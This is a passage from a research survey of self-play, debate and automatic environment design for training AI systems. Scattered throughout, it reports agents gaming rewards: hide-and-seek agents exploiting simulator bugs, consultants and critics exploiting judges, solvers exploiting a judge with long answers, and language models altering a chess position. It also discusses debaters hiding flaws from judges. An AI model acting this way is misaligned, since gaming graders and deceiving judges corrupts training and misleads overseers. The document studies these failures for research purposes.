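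G-Zero's gains were small but broader. The method is meant for open-ended tasks, yet its only decline was in chat, on Qwen. Llama, however, gained most in chat. The improvement in mathematics is more surprising, since over 70 percent of the training examples were requests for advice, writing and other open-ended help. This gain cannot come from pleasing a judge, because a computer can check the mathematics answers exactly.

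### Whether self-play needs outside information

R-Zero and G-Zero use only the model's existing knowledge, while SCOPE and POP supply documents. *SPICE* (2025) argues that documents matter because, without them, the model trains on its own false statements and the proposer has no information that the solver lacks. In its system, the proposer writes questions from web pages and the solver answers them, as in SCOPE, but the answers are short enough for a rule to check. The paper reports better results in mathematics and general reasoning than self-play methods without documents.

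Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) generalize this argument in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*. When one model invents the tasks, solves them and checks the answers, it uses the same trained weights for all three, so the loop can produce any amount of text without giving the solver anything new to learn. The solver's improvement depends on how much of that text it can turn into reusable knowledge.

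To define this, they consider all the models that fit within a given size and computing budget. For data *X*, they choose the model *P* that minimises

|*P*| + E[log 1/*P*(*X*)].

The first term is the length of the model's description, and the second is the average information that the model still fails to predict. For the best model, the first term measures the learnable structure in the data and the second measures what looks like noise. A page of repeated letters has little of either, while a page of coin flips, like the coin questions in Noam Brown's example, is all noise. Useful tasks contain patterns that the solver can learn but hasn't yet.

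Liu and colleagues name three conditions for continued improvement. Inventing and checking tasks must be easier than solving them, and both must improve along with the solver. The model's size or computing budget must grow, since patterns too complex for the model look like noise. And the system must seek new information from outside. They point out that R-Zero's performance peaked early and then fell, and that some other systems avoid a similar decline by periodically checking the judge against known answers.

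The rules of Go determined who had won each of AlphaGo Zero's games, which its network could not reliably predict, so its weeks of improvement without any documents need not contradict the third condition. A Python interpreter similarly gives a model the true output of a program, even if the model predicted something else. A vote among the solver's attempts provides no such correction. Exact verifiers may be so useful in self-play partly because they keep supplying information that the model lacks. A document can partly fill this role when no verifier exists.

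The experiments are consistent with this account but don't prove it. When SCOPE's designers removed the gates that tied tasks to their articles, all the improvement disappeared, but the tasks also became less varied. G-Zero improved for two rounds without documents, too few to show whether it would have stalled. Kwan and colleagues also warn that a proposer could turn misinformation or stereotypes in its source documents into training tasks, and that their quality gates do not check for harmful content.

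There are still few results of this kind to compare. POP and SCOPE appeared within about a month of each other in 2026, and both claim to be the first of their kind for open-ended tasks. Yu and colleagues surveyed studies of self-play with language models and found them concentrated in fields where a computer can verify the answer. They see this as support for Jason Wei's view that ease of verification drives progress. The concentration could also reflect convenience, since a researcher with a proof checker can measure success without first having to justify the choice of judge. Scientific discovery may be harder still. Yu and colleagues note that the standards for judging a result may become clear only after extensive experiments. If so, a judge could not write a reliable rubric at the start.

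## Turning an open-ended task into a game with an exact outcome

Rubrics and votes are meant to measure how good an answer is. Another approach is to build a game around the task, with a result that a program or a judge can declare, in the hope that players who do the task well will win. In SpyRL, a system from July 2026, five players write about the same text and then try to work out which of them saw only part of it. In debate, which OpenAI researchers proposed in 2018, two copies of a model argue and a judge picks the winner.

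### Five writers and one spy

SpyRL borrows an idea from the way language models learn in the first place. A program can hide a word in a sentence and check whether the model restores it, without anyone having to write an answer key. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *From RLVR to RLSVR*, instead hide part of a document from one player, so that the program knows a fact the players have to discover. Their game resembles the party game Who Is the Spy?. When the task is to summarise, a round works as follows:

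1. The program picks a long government report and chooses one of five players at random as the spy.
2. The other four players, the civilians, receive the whole report. The spy receives it with one continuous stretch, 20 percent of the text, masked.
3. Every player writes a summary. The same model writes for all five.
4. Each player reads the five summaries and votes for the one it thinks the spy wrote.
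5. The program rewards the players separately for their votes and for their summaries.

In the story-writing game, the program masks 20 percent of the story prompt. In the mathematics game, it masks 40 percent of a mathematical text, and each player uses the unmasked text it receives to write and solve a problem.

A vote earns 1 if it names the spy and 0 otherwise. The reward for writing depends on how many votes each player receives. If the spy receives *m*ᵤ votes, civilian *j* receives *m*ⱼ, and the *n* civilians receive *m̄* on average, the rewards are

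spy: −β(*m*ᵤ − *m̄*)

civilian *j*: (β/*n*)(*m*ᵤ − *m̄*) − λ(*m*ⱼ − *m̄*).

The coefficient β sets the stakes between the spy and the civilians, while λ sets how much a civilian loses by looking more suspicious than the other civilians. Suppose both are 1, the spy gets three votes, and the civilians get 1, 1, 0 and 0, an average of 0.5.

| Player | Votes | Calculation | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
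| Spy | 3 | −(3 − 0.5) | −2.5 |
| Civilians 1 and 2 | 1 each | 2.5/4 − (1 − 0.5) | 0.125 each |
| Civilians 3 and 4 | 0 each | 2.5/4 − (0 − 0.5) | 1.125 each |

The five rewards sum to zero. All four civilians saw the same report, but the two that drew no suspicion earned nine times as much as the two that did. A civilian therefore competes with the other civilians as well as the spy.

The spy has a handicap, so its rewards tend to be lower however well it writes. To correct for this, Wang and colleagues compare each reward with a running average for the same role. With this correction, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's average on seven reasoning tests rose from 41.4 to 50.4, while without it the average fell to 37.5.

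Training also alternates between writing and voting. It switches to writing once the votes are right about 90 percent of the time, and back to voting when about 40 percent are wrong. When the team trained both at once, poor early votes gave the writers misleading rewards. The average on five mathematics tests fell from 42.4 to 35.3, whereas alternating raised it to 50.8.

### What the program knows and what the voters think

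The spy's identity is certain, so the program can reward the votes exactly. It can also count the votes exactly, but a writer's reward depends on how other players judged its work, and they may be wrong. The paper's abstract says the voting outcomes provide "fully verifiable rewards", while a comment in its pseudocode calls the writers' rewards "non-verifiable".

The exact fact still helps the writers indirectly by letting the voters keep improving. On a test of 500 mathematics problems, the full method raised the Qwen model's accuracy from 68.2 to 79.5 percent. Accuracy reached only 72.3 percent when Wang and colleagues stopped training the voters, and 71.6 percent when they removed the spy and gave every player the same text.

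In the story game, however, voters judge the quality of the writing as well as looking for missing information. The signs of a spy listed in their instructions include a shallow story, weak narrative craft, low creativity and a poor match with the other stories. This list is similar to the rubrics that other systems give a judge. Voters are also told that the spy saw no prompt, although in the paper's main text the spy sees a prompt with a fifth of it masked. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the improvement in stories comes from hiding text and how much comes from asking a model which story is worst.

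To check whether votes reflect quality, the team ran 100 games of summarising and 100 of story-writing, and had GPT-4o rank the five texts in each. Players who received more votes had worse average ranks. This is encouraging, but the figures include the spies, whose handicap could cause both worse writing and more votes. The same pattern could appear even if votes were only weakly related to the relative quality of the civilians' work, which λ rewards. Comparing only the civilians would have been a stricter test.

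### Better stories, and a loss from the mathematics game

Ten PhD students each ranked anonymous responses to 40 creative writing prompts, 400 in total. They placed SpyRL's response above the untrained model's for 80 percent of the prompts in one collection and 85 percent in another. They also preferred SpyRL's responses to Absolute Zero's 74 and 72 percent of the time, and to R-Zero's slightly more often. Only one person read each prompt's responses, so we can't tell how far readers agree with each other, but the preference is too strong to be a quirk of GPT-4o.

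The comparison with rubric rewards is closer. Wang and colleagues trained another copy of the model using GPT-4o to score its stories against rubrics, which cost about $900. SpyRL, which needed no outside judge, won 48.9 percent of comparisons with this model on one collection and 48.2 percent on the other. It did slightly better on novelty and emotion and worse on coherence and consistency. Training with the game therefore worked about as well as training with GPT-4o's scores, and cost less. Against a model trained with rubric scores from a smaller judge, Qwen3.5-27B, SpyRL won 59.3 and 56.2 percent.

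Training on one game did not always help with another task. After training on the summarising game, the model's stories beat the untrained model's 59.1 percent of the time. After training on the mathematics game, its stories won only 40.9 percent of the time, and its summaries also got worse. All three games use the same reward formulas and have an equally exact answer to who the spy was. What the model learned depended on the work it had to do to avoid suspicion.

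### Qualities that a missing passage cannot reveal

Masking part of a text tests whether a writer has read and used all of it. It is worse at catching mistakes that a civilian could make as easily as the spy. If a government report contains a false statistic, four players may repeat it and look trustworthy because they agree. The players are also likely to share bad habits, because one model writes for all of them. If every summary is too long or every story ends with the same kind of moral, no player stands out. The game also doesn't directly test whether a text is useful to its reader or harmful to someone else.

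The game may even reward worse summaries. If a report contains dozens of budget figures, a civilian could allay suspicion by quoting some from every chapter, since the spy is missing one stretch of the text, but a good summary would leave most of them out. This example is hypothetical, and the results do not show that SpyRL's players learned to do this.

Novelty was among the qualities on which SpyRL improved most, even though voters are instructed to suspect a story unlike the others, which could have discouraged originality. A rule that looks harmful may matter little in practice, so designers need to measure its effect after training.

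Let *W* be a model's chance of winning the game and *Q* the quality of its work by some outside standard. The two are the same for a designer who wants only a winning Go program, but they can differ in an open-ended task. Training favours changes that raise *W*. An exact outcome ensures that the program measures *W* correctly, but not that these changes also raise *Q*. Even if *W* and *Q* are correlated at the start, training may produce a way of winning that no early player used and that does not improve the work. In the hypothetical summarising game, quoting figures might at first be a sign of careful reading. Once every player has learned to quote them just to win, *W* could keep rising while *Q* falls.

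### Debate as a game for honest players

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) looked for a game in which the best way to win would be to tell the truth. In their game, two copies of a model each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which copy gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and the model trains by self-play.

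"AI safety via debate" gives the example of two debaters answering a question about where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't need to have thought of passports or known about the express service. Each debater has a reason to bring up whatever the other left out, and the judge only has to decide the last point in dispute.

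Debate depends on the central claim of Irving and colleagues' paper, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, an honest debater can expose a dishonest one, and a judge who knows much less than either can still pick the right side. The paper compares the judge to a Go novice who cannot tell whether a move by AlphaZero is good. Another copy of AlphaZero can answer the move, and the two can play on until anyone can count the score. The paper also describes AlphaZero as a debate model with the rules of Go in place of the human judge.

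A counting problem shows what a weak judge might be able to decide. Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers there are up to 2³⁰, about a billion, and how many fall in each half of that range. If her total is wrong, at least one of the half counts must be wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in two and gives a count for each part, and they repeat the process. After 30 rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to test whether it is prime.

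Irving and colleagues generalise this using complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. A judge who can make only quick checks can verify answers to problems in NP. If two debaters play perfectly, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, which includes perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of moves. They stress that this is an analogy, since real models do not play perfectly and people are not reliable algorithms.

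*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) says that if a debate protocol works, the debater arguing for the correct answer always has a strategy that earns more on average than its opponent can. Training both sides to win through self-play should therefore favour the truth. But *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) shows that even perfect play may leave the judge short of the truth. In its simplified model, the best answers lie between two beliefs the judge could end up with, depending on which debater argues first. If those beliefs were 40 and 60 percent and the true value was 90 percent, a winning answer could be off by as much as 50 percentage points.

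### Debaters that learned to quote

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) tested whether training debaters to win helps a judge. It used difficult multiple-choice questions about short stories. One debater defended the right answer and the other a tempting wrong one. Both could read the story, but the judge saw only the passages they quoted. Each debater made an opening speech and one reply.

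The debaters were copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and the judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo the team had trained on human verdicts. A speech earned a higher reward when the judge ended up more confident in the side it argued for. The reward did not depend on which answer was correct, so the debaters had no direct incentive to help the judge choose the correct one.

During training, the debaters' win rate against other versions of themselves rose from 31 to 67 percent. The judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points on 433 questions, a gain that is small but very unlikely to be due to chance. For comparison, Arnesen and colleagues also trained "consultants", which argued for an assigned answer without an opponent. The rate at which consultants convinced the judge rose from 36 to about 50 percent, but the judge became no more accurate. So *W* rose in both cases, but *Q* rose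 only in debate.

The trained debaters quoted almost twice as much of the story as before, while the consultants quoted less and repeated themselves more. The debaters' skill also carried over to GPT-4o, a judge they had not trained with. Their win rates under the two judges had a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.51 for the consultants. This suggests that the consultants had learned to exploit the original judge's weaknesses.

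Refutation, which is supposed to make debate work, added little to the judge's accuracy. The judge was right 77 percent of the time with debates and 75 percent when it read two consultants who had argued for opposite answers without seeing each other's speeches. It was just as accurate when the debates included no reply. The judge seems to have benefited mainly from seeing evidence for both sides. Arnesen and colleagues also caution that their debaters' advantage over the judge came from having read the story. A debater that reasons better than its judge might be harder to supervise.

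### A lie that nobody can locate

Experiments with human debaters had already revealed a more basic problem. *Debate Update*, BlueDot Narrated's audio version of a 2020 post by the researcher Beth Barnes, reports that a dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to find. Barnes called this the obfuscated arguments problem and had no solution to it.

Suppose Alice claims that a number several hundred digits long is prime, when it is really the product of two large primes. A standard test quickly shows both debaters that the claim is false, but it does not reveal a factor. Alice divides the numbers below it into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob knows at least one of these claims is false. To find out which, he would have to factor the number, and no known method can do that in a reasonable time. If he guesses, Alice can divide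 the range he picks into ten more. The 2018 theorem avoids this difficulty by assuming the debaters have unlimited computing power.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, respond by changing what Bob has to do. He no longer needs to find the false claim:

1. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into several subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each one is true.
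3. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. The debate continues on that subclaim.
4. In the last round, human judgement replaces Bob's estimates.

Alice earns more the further off Bob's estimate is, but only if she gets the direction right, so she gains little from a flaw she cannot find. Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither debater can tell which. Bob can give each a 90 percent chance of being true. The one Alice picks is probably true, so his estimate will be off by only 0.1. If she hides the flaw the same way in the next round, the error shrinks to about 0.01.

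This solution puts honest provers with delicate arguments at a disadvantage. If a conclusion needs every one of many steps to be right, Bob can cast doubt on it by slightly lowering each estimate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require honest arguments to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if changing the probability of each subclaim by at most ε changes the conclusion with probability at most ρε. Suppose the conclusion is that most studies support a drug, and two-thirds of them do. Overturning it would require a sixth of all studies to be wrong, which is a quarter of the supportive ones, so ρ is 4. If only 50 of 99 studies support the drug, one error is enough to overturn the conclusion, and ρ is 50. The protocol rejects a true claim if every available argument for it is too unstable.

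The theorem also guarantees an honest Alice only a small reward. After *d* levels of subclaims, her average payoff is at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1), which is 1/256 when ρ is 4 and *d* is 3. A July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem that came from an earlier definition of stability.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Bob can win at once by showing that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors. Otherwise he contests one of her subclaims, picked at random with probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument. Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support her, but fewer than half do. At least 17 of those 66 claims must be false, so a random pick will find a false one at least a quarter of the time.

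With three levels of such arguments, a single debate has at least a 1/64 chance of exposing the lie. Repeating the debate 300 times raises this to about 99 percent, whereas checking every claim at the lowest level would mean checking 970,299 claims (99³). Honesty is also the best strategy for each side whatever the other does, which should make training easier. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol that treats human judgement as a black box can do substantially better on these problems.

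Both protocols assume that the judge answers the simplest questions correctly. They use a reliable judgement about a small point to settle a large one, which lets them deal with lies that are hard to find. They do not protect against a judge who is wrong about the small points too.

### Self-play's new home and its judges

In a November 2025 interview with Patel, Ilya Sutskever said self-play was attractive because it could create models using computing power alone, without data. But he said contests between agents, as researchers had run them in the past, were "too narrow" and good only for skills such as negotiation and strategy. He added that self-play "did find a home, but just in a different form", and gave as examples debate, contests between a prover and a verifier, and judges rewarded for finding mistakes, though he conceded that these might not exactly be self-play.

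Li and colleagues point to some evidence that supports Sutskever: large-scale training in mathematics in which one model criticises a proof and another criticises that criticism. SpyRL suggests that the older kind of contest need not be so narrow. It is a bluffing game, but it improved the model's mathematics because the players had to do mathematics to win. Sutskever also expects competition to make agents try different approaches. Whether it does also depends on the rules, since a player in SpyRL has a reason to resemble the others.

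Whether debate suits this role depends on how well judges perform as training continues. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), an AI model supplies the rewards. With debate, the judge's performance held up during training, and the model that gave the answers reached a higher peak accuracy without the usual decline afterwards. The paper also describes another 2026 experiment, in which a weaker model judged debates about mathematics. Answers also became more accurate, but the critic learned to persuade the judge with spurious objections. In a third experiment, adding a critic improved accuracy, but optimising the critic through self-play added little.

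Human judges might be harder to fool, but training requires far more verdicts than people have time to give. Irving and colleagues planned from the start to train models to predict human judges' verdicts. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) suggests in its title that these models may lack an ability debate relies on. The paper calls the exploitation of judges an open challenge and proposes using several judges at once. According to theoretical work it cites, a dishonest debater could win by exploiting a judge's systematic errors, and a diverse jury might reduce that risk.

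## Whether environment and rule design inherit the specification problem

SpyRL's designers had to decide how much text to mask, and the inventors of debate had to decide who speaks when. People also had to invent the rules of Go, though they did so long before anyone trained a program to play it. Self-play may therefore just replace the work of writing a reward with the work of choosing the agents' environment, rules and permitted actions. If so, agents should learn to exploit mistakes in these choices as they would exploit mistakes in a reward.

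### Problems that no designer has to write

People who favour autocurricula mostly want to save labour. After its sumo-wrestling experiments in 2017, OpenAI argued that people could design separate tasks to teach tackling, ducking and faking, but that this would take effort and ingenuity. The agents' behaviour would also be no more complex than the problems people posed. Training agents against opponents that keep improving would avoid this limit.

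Leibo and colleagues call the work of inventing enough training environments the "problem problem", and compare it to designing video games. They think nature solved it through interaction between species. For instance, early photosynthesising organisms added oxygen to the atmosphere, which changed the conditions for everything that evolved later. In the same way, they argue, agents that adapt to each other can produce a curriculum "without any need for environmental engineering".

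They also admit that such a curriculum can cycle through the same strategies in rock-paper-scissors, as it can in matching pennies. Go seems to avoid this because it has so many possible strategies. Whether competition leads to progress thus depends partly on the game, which the designer chooses.

### Six stages of hide-and-seek

OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment is a good test of the relocation claim, because the researchers built the world themselves and described what went wrong. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, teams of one to three hiders and one to three seekers play in a simulated arena with random walls, three to nine movable boxes and two ramps. Agents can move, grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that locked an object can unlock it.

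A game lasts 240 steps. During the first 96, the preparation phase, the seekers cannot move and nobody earns a reward. At each later step, the hiders earn +1 if all of them are out of sight and −1 if a seeker can see any of them. The seekers earn the opposite. An agent that strays too far outside an 18-metre square receives −10.

Nothing in this reward mentions boxes or ramps, yet the agents learned to use both:

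1. The hiders ran away and the seekers chased them.
2. After about 25 million games, the hiders began pushing boxes together and locking them to make forts.
3. After another 75 million, the seekers learned to push a ramp up to a fort and jump in.
4. Ten million games later, the hiders were dragging the ramps to the edge of the arena and locking them there before they built anything.
5. After 380 million games in total, the seekers discovered "box surfing". They moved a box next to a locked ramp, climbed onto the box and rode it to the fort.
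6. The hiders responded by locking all the boxes during the preparation phase. Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools* (2019) puts this stage at 458 million games.

The researchers had expected the fourth stage to be the last.

### Which exploits to keep

Box surfing works because agents in the simulation can push themselves along even when they are not touching the ground. An agent holding the box beneath it therefore takes the box with it, which a person standing on a crate cannot do. Bowen Baker, one of the designers, told Quanta Magazine that the team had not expected it, "but it was exciting when it did" happen. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* counts box surfing as one of the six strategies. Its closing discussion also lists it among the ways agents exploited small inaccuracies in the environment, and calls for research on environments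 that do not produce such unwanted behaviour.

Synced's *Why Playing Hide-and-Seek Could Lead AI to Humanlike Intelligence* (2019) describes two other discoveries that the researchers tried to stop.

| Behaviour | What made it possible | What the designers did |
|---|---|---|
| Seekers rode on boxes | Agents could push themselves along without touching the ground | Kept it and counted it as a stage |
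| Hiders left the arena altogether | Leaving had no cost | Added the penalty of −10 |
| Hiders pushed a ramp into a corner until it passed through the wall and vanished | An error in the simulated contact between objects | Tried to fix the physics |

Packt Hub adds that seekers learned to launch themselves upwards by running at a ramp from the right angle.

Each of these behaviours helped one team to win, so the reward gave no basis for treating them differently. People made the distinction after watching the agents play. Yi Wu, another of the designers, told Synced that "before it happens, you never know", and that the team noticed the agents doing something strange and then tried to repair the physics. A plausible reason for keeping box surfing is that the hiders could respond to it and the contest continued, whereas seekers could do little about a ramp that no longer existed.

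Hiders that flee the arena are a standard case of specification gaming, like the boat that circled the lagoon. The designers dealt with it in the usual way, by adding a term to the reward and choosing its size. On this evidence, competition did not remove the need for reward engineering, although the designers had to add only one term.

### How much the world matters

The team also changed the arena but kept the reward the same. With one agent on each side and seven boxes of fixed shapes, the agents went through all six stages when the walls were random. Without walls they reached only two, and the hiders ran around using boxes as shields. Building a fort without walls takes more boxes and more coordination, so the hiders were less likely to discover it by accident.

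Even a small change to the environment could alter the agents' behavior in a way nobody could have predicted from the rules. In one variant, hiders earned extra reward for eating food while hidden, and each pellet a hider ate reappeared elsewhere in a central square. When the square's sides were a fifth as long as the arena's, the hiders learned to build a fort around the whole square, but when the sides were a quarter as long, the hiders ignored the food and built a small fort for themselves.

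In another variant, seekers earned 3 points for each pellet they collected and hiders lost 3. The designers hoped the hiders would build a large fort around the food. Instead, the hiders used the preparation phase to push the motionless seekers into a corner and shut them in with long boxes. The designers had frozen the seekers to give the hiders time to build, but had not thought to stop the hiders from moving them. The team rightly reported this as a surprising example of teamwork, though someone who wanted to study fort-building would have called it a loophole.

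### Regret and three mazes

If designing environments takes so much work, a program might learn to do it. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, trained one to build mazes for another agent. Their method is called PAIRED, short for Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design. It involves three programs: a maze builder, the learner, and a second agent that attempts the same mazes. The builder's reward is the learner's regret,

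regret = *U*(second agent) − *U*(learner),

where *U* is the reward an agent earns in the maze. The builder and the second agent train to increase the regret, and the learner trains to reduce it. Suppose that reaching the goal earns 1 and failing earns 0.

| Maze | Second agent | Learner | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walls cut off the goal | 0 | 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| Both agents reach the goal easily | 1 | 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
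| Only the second agent reaches the goal | 1 | 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 |

A builder rewarded whenever the learner failed would wall off the goal. Regret removes that incentive, because the second agent can't reach a walled-off goal either. It can also steer the builder away from mazes that are much too hard. If agents receive more reward for reaching the goal quickly, say 0.9 in a simple maze and 0.6 in a long one, the builder gains most from the easiest maze that the learner still fails.

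Dennis and colleagues tested the learners on mazes that people had designed. Learners trained with PAIRED solved a labyrinth in 40 percent of trials and a harder maze in 18 percent. Those trained against a builder that was itself trained only to make them fail solved the labyrinth in 10 percent of trials and never solved the harder maze. Those trained on random layouts solved neither.

People still made the most important choices. They decided that the world was a grid, that the builder could place only a start, a goal and obstacles, and that the learner had to reach the goal. The builder could not add a locked door or ask the learner to bring something back.

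The theory behind PAIRED also assumes something close to a crisp win condition. Dennis and colleagues prove that a learner with the lowest possible worst-case regret will succeed wherever success is possible, provided that some learner could do so. But the proof requires the gap in reward between the worst success and the best failure to be larger than the spread of rewards within either group.

Suppose successes earn between 0.8 and 1 and failures between 0 and 0.2. Failing a solvable maze then produces a regret of at least 0.6, while a clumsy success produces at most 0.2, so success is always the safer choice. If a clumsy success could earn as little as 0.3, its regret might reach 0.7, and a near miss might produce a regret of only 0.1. The learner with the lowest worst-case regret might then sometimes fail, so a clear gap between the rewards for success and failure is no less important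 here when the environment is automated.

### Chance events and impossible tasks

PAIRED estimates regret by comparing the second agent's best attempt with the learner's average, which could mislead the builder if luck affected the result. If the builder could add a gate that opens at random half the time, and each agent made four attempts, the second agent would get through at least once with probability 15/16, while the learner's average would be about 0.5. The estimated regret would be 0.94 − 0.5 = 0.44, although neither agent had anything to learn. The mazes in the experiment had no such gates, but Noam Brown's example of a setter who asks about a coin flip shows the same weakness.

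Kanitscheider and Edwards (2022) faced a similar problem. *AutoDIME* describes the search for conditions that produce interesting skills as "time-consuming and laborious", and Kanitscheider had worked on the original hide-and-seek experiment. They trained a teacher program to choose where the boxes and ramp started in an enlarged version of a simpler arena. With random starting positions, the hiders learned to keep the ramp away from the seekers in only 25 percent of training runs.

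A teacher rewarded for the error in the agents' forecasts of their own scores raised this to 100 percent, and one rewarded for the disagreement between two such forecasts reached 89 percent. In a separate maze test, however, the first teacher tended to choose environments with unpredictable results. The second did so much less, because two forecasts can agree on the odds of a random outcome. The designers no longer had to place boxes themselves, but they had to find a suitable reward for the teacher.

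Most earlier work of this kind varied the environment but not the task. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues, 2025) varies both. Its system, ATLAS, pairs a set of rooms with an instruction such as "go to a ball, then go to a red square". Random pairs are usually impossible to solve, for example because the instruction mentions a red door and the rooms have no doors. Agents trained on random pairs solved almost none of the test problems, while agents trained on pairs with high estimated regret did far better.

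People still supplied the list of objects, colours and commands, and wrote 150 test problems by hand. As automation improves, people seem to go from drawing each maze to deciding what a maze may contain, and then what an instruction may ask for.

### Practising under the wrong conditions

A curriculum can also do harm when every rule is correct and no agent exploits anything. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2022), in *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design*, show this with a simple game. An agent makes its way through several rooms and then chooses between an apple and a banana, without knowing which is correct. The apple is correct in 70 percent of games and earns 3 points. The banana is correct in the other 30 percent and earns 10. The average rewards are:

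- always choosing the apple: 0.7 × 3 = 2.1;
- always choosing the banana: 0.3 × 10 = 3.0.

The banana is the better choice unless the apple is correct more than 77 percent of the time. Suppose a curriculum happens to select games in which the apple is correct 80 percent of the time. During training, the apple earns an average of 2.4 and the banana 2.0, so the agent learns to choose the apple. That choice is right for the training games, but in the real game it earns an average of 2.1, while the banana would earn 3.0.

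In the experiment, a curriculum based on regret kept changing which fruit was usually correct, because each change led the learner to make mistakes. The learner did worse than one trained on random games. When Jiang and colleagues fixed how often each fruit was correct to its real frequency and let the curriculum vary only the rooms, the learner did better than both earlier learners.

A later experiment used a driving game with patches of invisible ice, which covered about 6 percent of the track on average. The curriculum showed drivers less ice than random selection did, probably because they could earn higher scores on clear tracks, which left more room for regret. One might have expected the opposite, since a curriculum that selects for difficulty could show too much ice and produce a timid driver. The table shows average scores on new tracks.

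| Training | Realistic amount of ice | Ice on 40 percent of the track |
|---|---|---|
| Random tracks | 581 | 95 |
| Curriculum based on regret | 543 | 43 |
| Same curriculum, with ice at its real frequency | 618 | 75 |
| SAMPLR | 616 | 195 |

With ten training runs for each method, the gap between 581 and 543 could be chance. The gap between 543 and 618 is too large to be chance, so the shift in conditions made the curriculum less effective.

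SAMPLR, the method Jiang and colleagues propose, lets the curriculum choose unusually icy tracks but corrects what the agent learns from them. At each step, a second simulator copies the car's situation and redraws the ice according to its real probability, given what the agent has experienced so far. The agent learns from what happens in this second simulator, so it gets practice on ice without learning to drive as if ice were common.

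*Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023), a thesis that includes this work, describes a general trade-off in which a curriculum brings benefits but also biases the data. To correct the bias, designers need to know how often each condition occurs in reality. Backgammon's rules determine the probability of each dice roll, but for driving, someone has to measure how often roads are icy.

### Asking a model what is interesting

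Regret does not measure whether a task is useful. In a simulated kitchen, an agent could learn to move a cup two centimetres to the left, then three, then four. Each task might be new and learnable, but few people would want an agent to spend its training on them. *OMNI* (2023) describes this as a central difficulty for open-ended learning, since nobody has found a way to quantify which tasks are interesting. It uses a model trained on large amounts of human-written text to judge this, in the hope that the model has learned human ideas of what is worth doing.

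*OMNI-EPIC* (2024) applies this to environments that a model writes as code. After the model produces a new task, the system finds the most similar tasks in its archive. A model then judges whether the new one is interesting, for example because it is novel, surprising or worthwhile. The paper compares this to the way researchers check the literature before publishing an idea.

This is a judge like those that other systems use to grade essays, except that it grades tasks. SCOPE's quality gates have a similar role. Someone who reads an agent's work can notice when a judge has rewarded a bad answer, but a mistaken judge of tasks may keep the agent from ever practising something useful. For example, a model that rated plumbing tasks as uninteresting could leave an agent unable to fix a tap, and no training score would reveal the gap. Training the task generator to score well with the judge would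 also be risky, because the generator could learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses, as SCOPE's solver did with long answers.

### Trying out new rules for chess

Self-play can also help people check rules before they adopt them. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020) explores alternative rules for chess, including a version without castling, the move that brings the king to safety behind its pawns. Because AlphaZero learns without human games, designers can change a rule, retrain it and see how a strong player handles a game that nobody has practised.

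Self-play makes some properties of a rule easy to measure. If two equally strong copies play 1,000 games, the typical random error in White's average score is at most about 1.6 percentage points, so a large advantage for White would be obvious. The same games also give the draw rate. They cannot show whether people will enjoy the new version, which is why annotated games matter.

This kind of test could catch faults as well as measure balance. A program that practised under the rules of the 1994 Caribbean Cup might well have discovered the value of an own goal before Barbados did. But the test depends on how well the programs play, and they may miss a loophole that someone else could find. KataGo played millions of games without learning to defend its ring-shaped groups, and OpenAI's seekers needed 380 million games to discover box surfing.

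### Environments for language-model agents

An environment for training language-model agents usually consists of software that the agent can use and the designers can reset, a set of tasks, and a grader that checks the result. AppWorld took months of work, which suggests that the "problem problem" applies here too. Explorer-Zero and Self-play SWE-RL generate tasks automatically, but people still decided which changes to an app count towards success and what makes a bug valid.

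Excess permissions can cause trouble, as they did in hide-and-seek. The language models could alter the chess position because their environment let them run general commands. OpenAI could have prevented box surfing by letting agents push themselves only while on the ground, and few people would have minded. A coding agent is harder to restrict because running commands is part of its job.

Graders also fail in a way that depends on how hard the tasks are. Suppose an agent solves a task with probability *p*, and the grader mistakenly passes 2 percent of failed attempts. The share of rewards that go to wrong answers is

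0.02(1 − *p*) / [*p* + 0.02(1 − *p*)].

| Chance of a correct answer | Share of rewards that go to wrong answers |
|---|---|
| 50 percent | 2 percent |
| 25 percent | 6 percent |
| 1 percent | 66 percent |

The grader is equally reliable in all three rows, but on tasks the agent can hardly ever solve, two-thirds of what it learns to repeat is wrong. A curriculum that keeps the success rate near one half or one quarter limits this damage, an advantage of autocurricula that has little to do with speed. The advantage disappears if the proposer learns to look for tasks on which the grader is unusually easy to fool. The solver's measured success rate would then look healthy while its real success rate was close to zero.

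### Whether relocation is worth it

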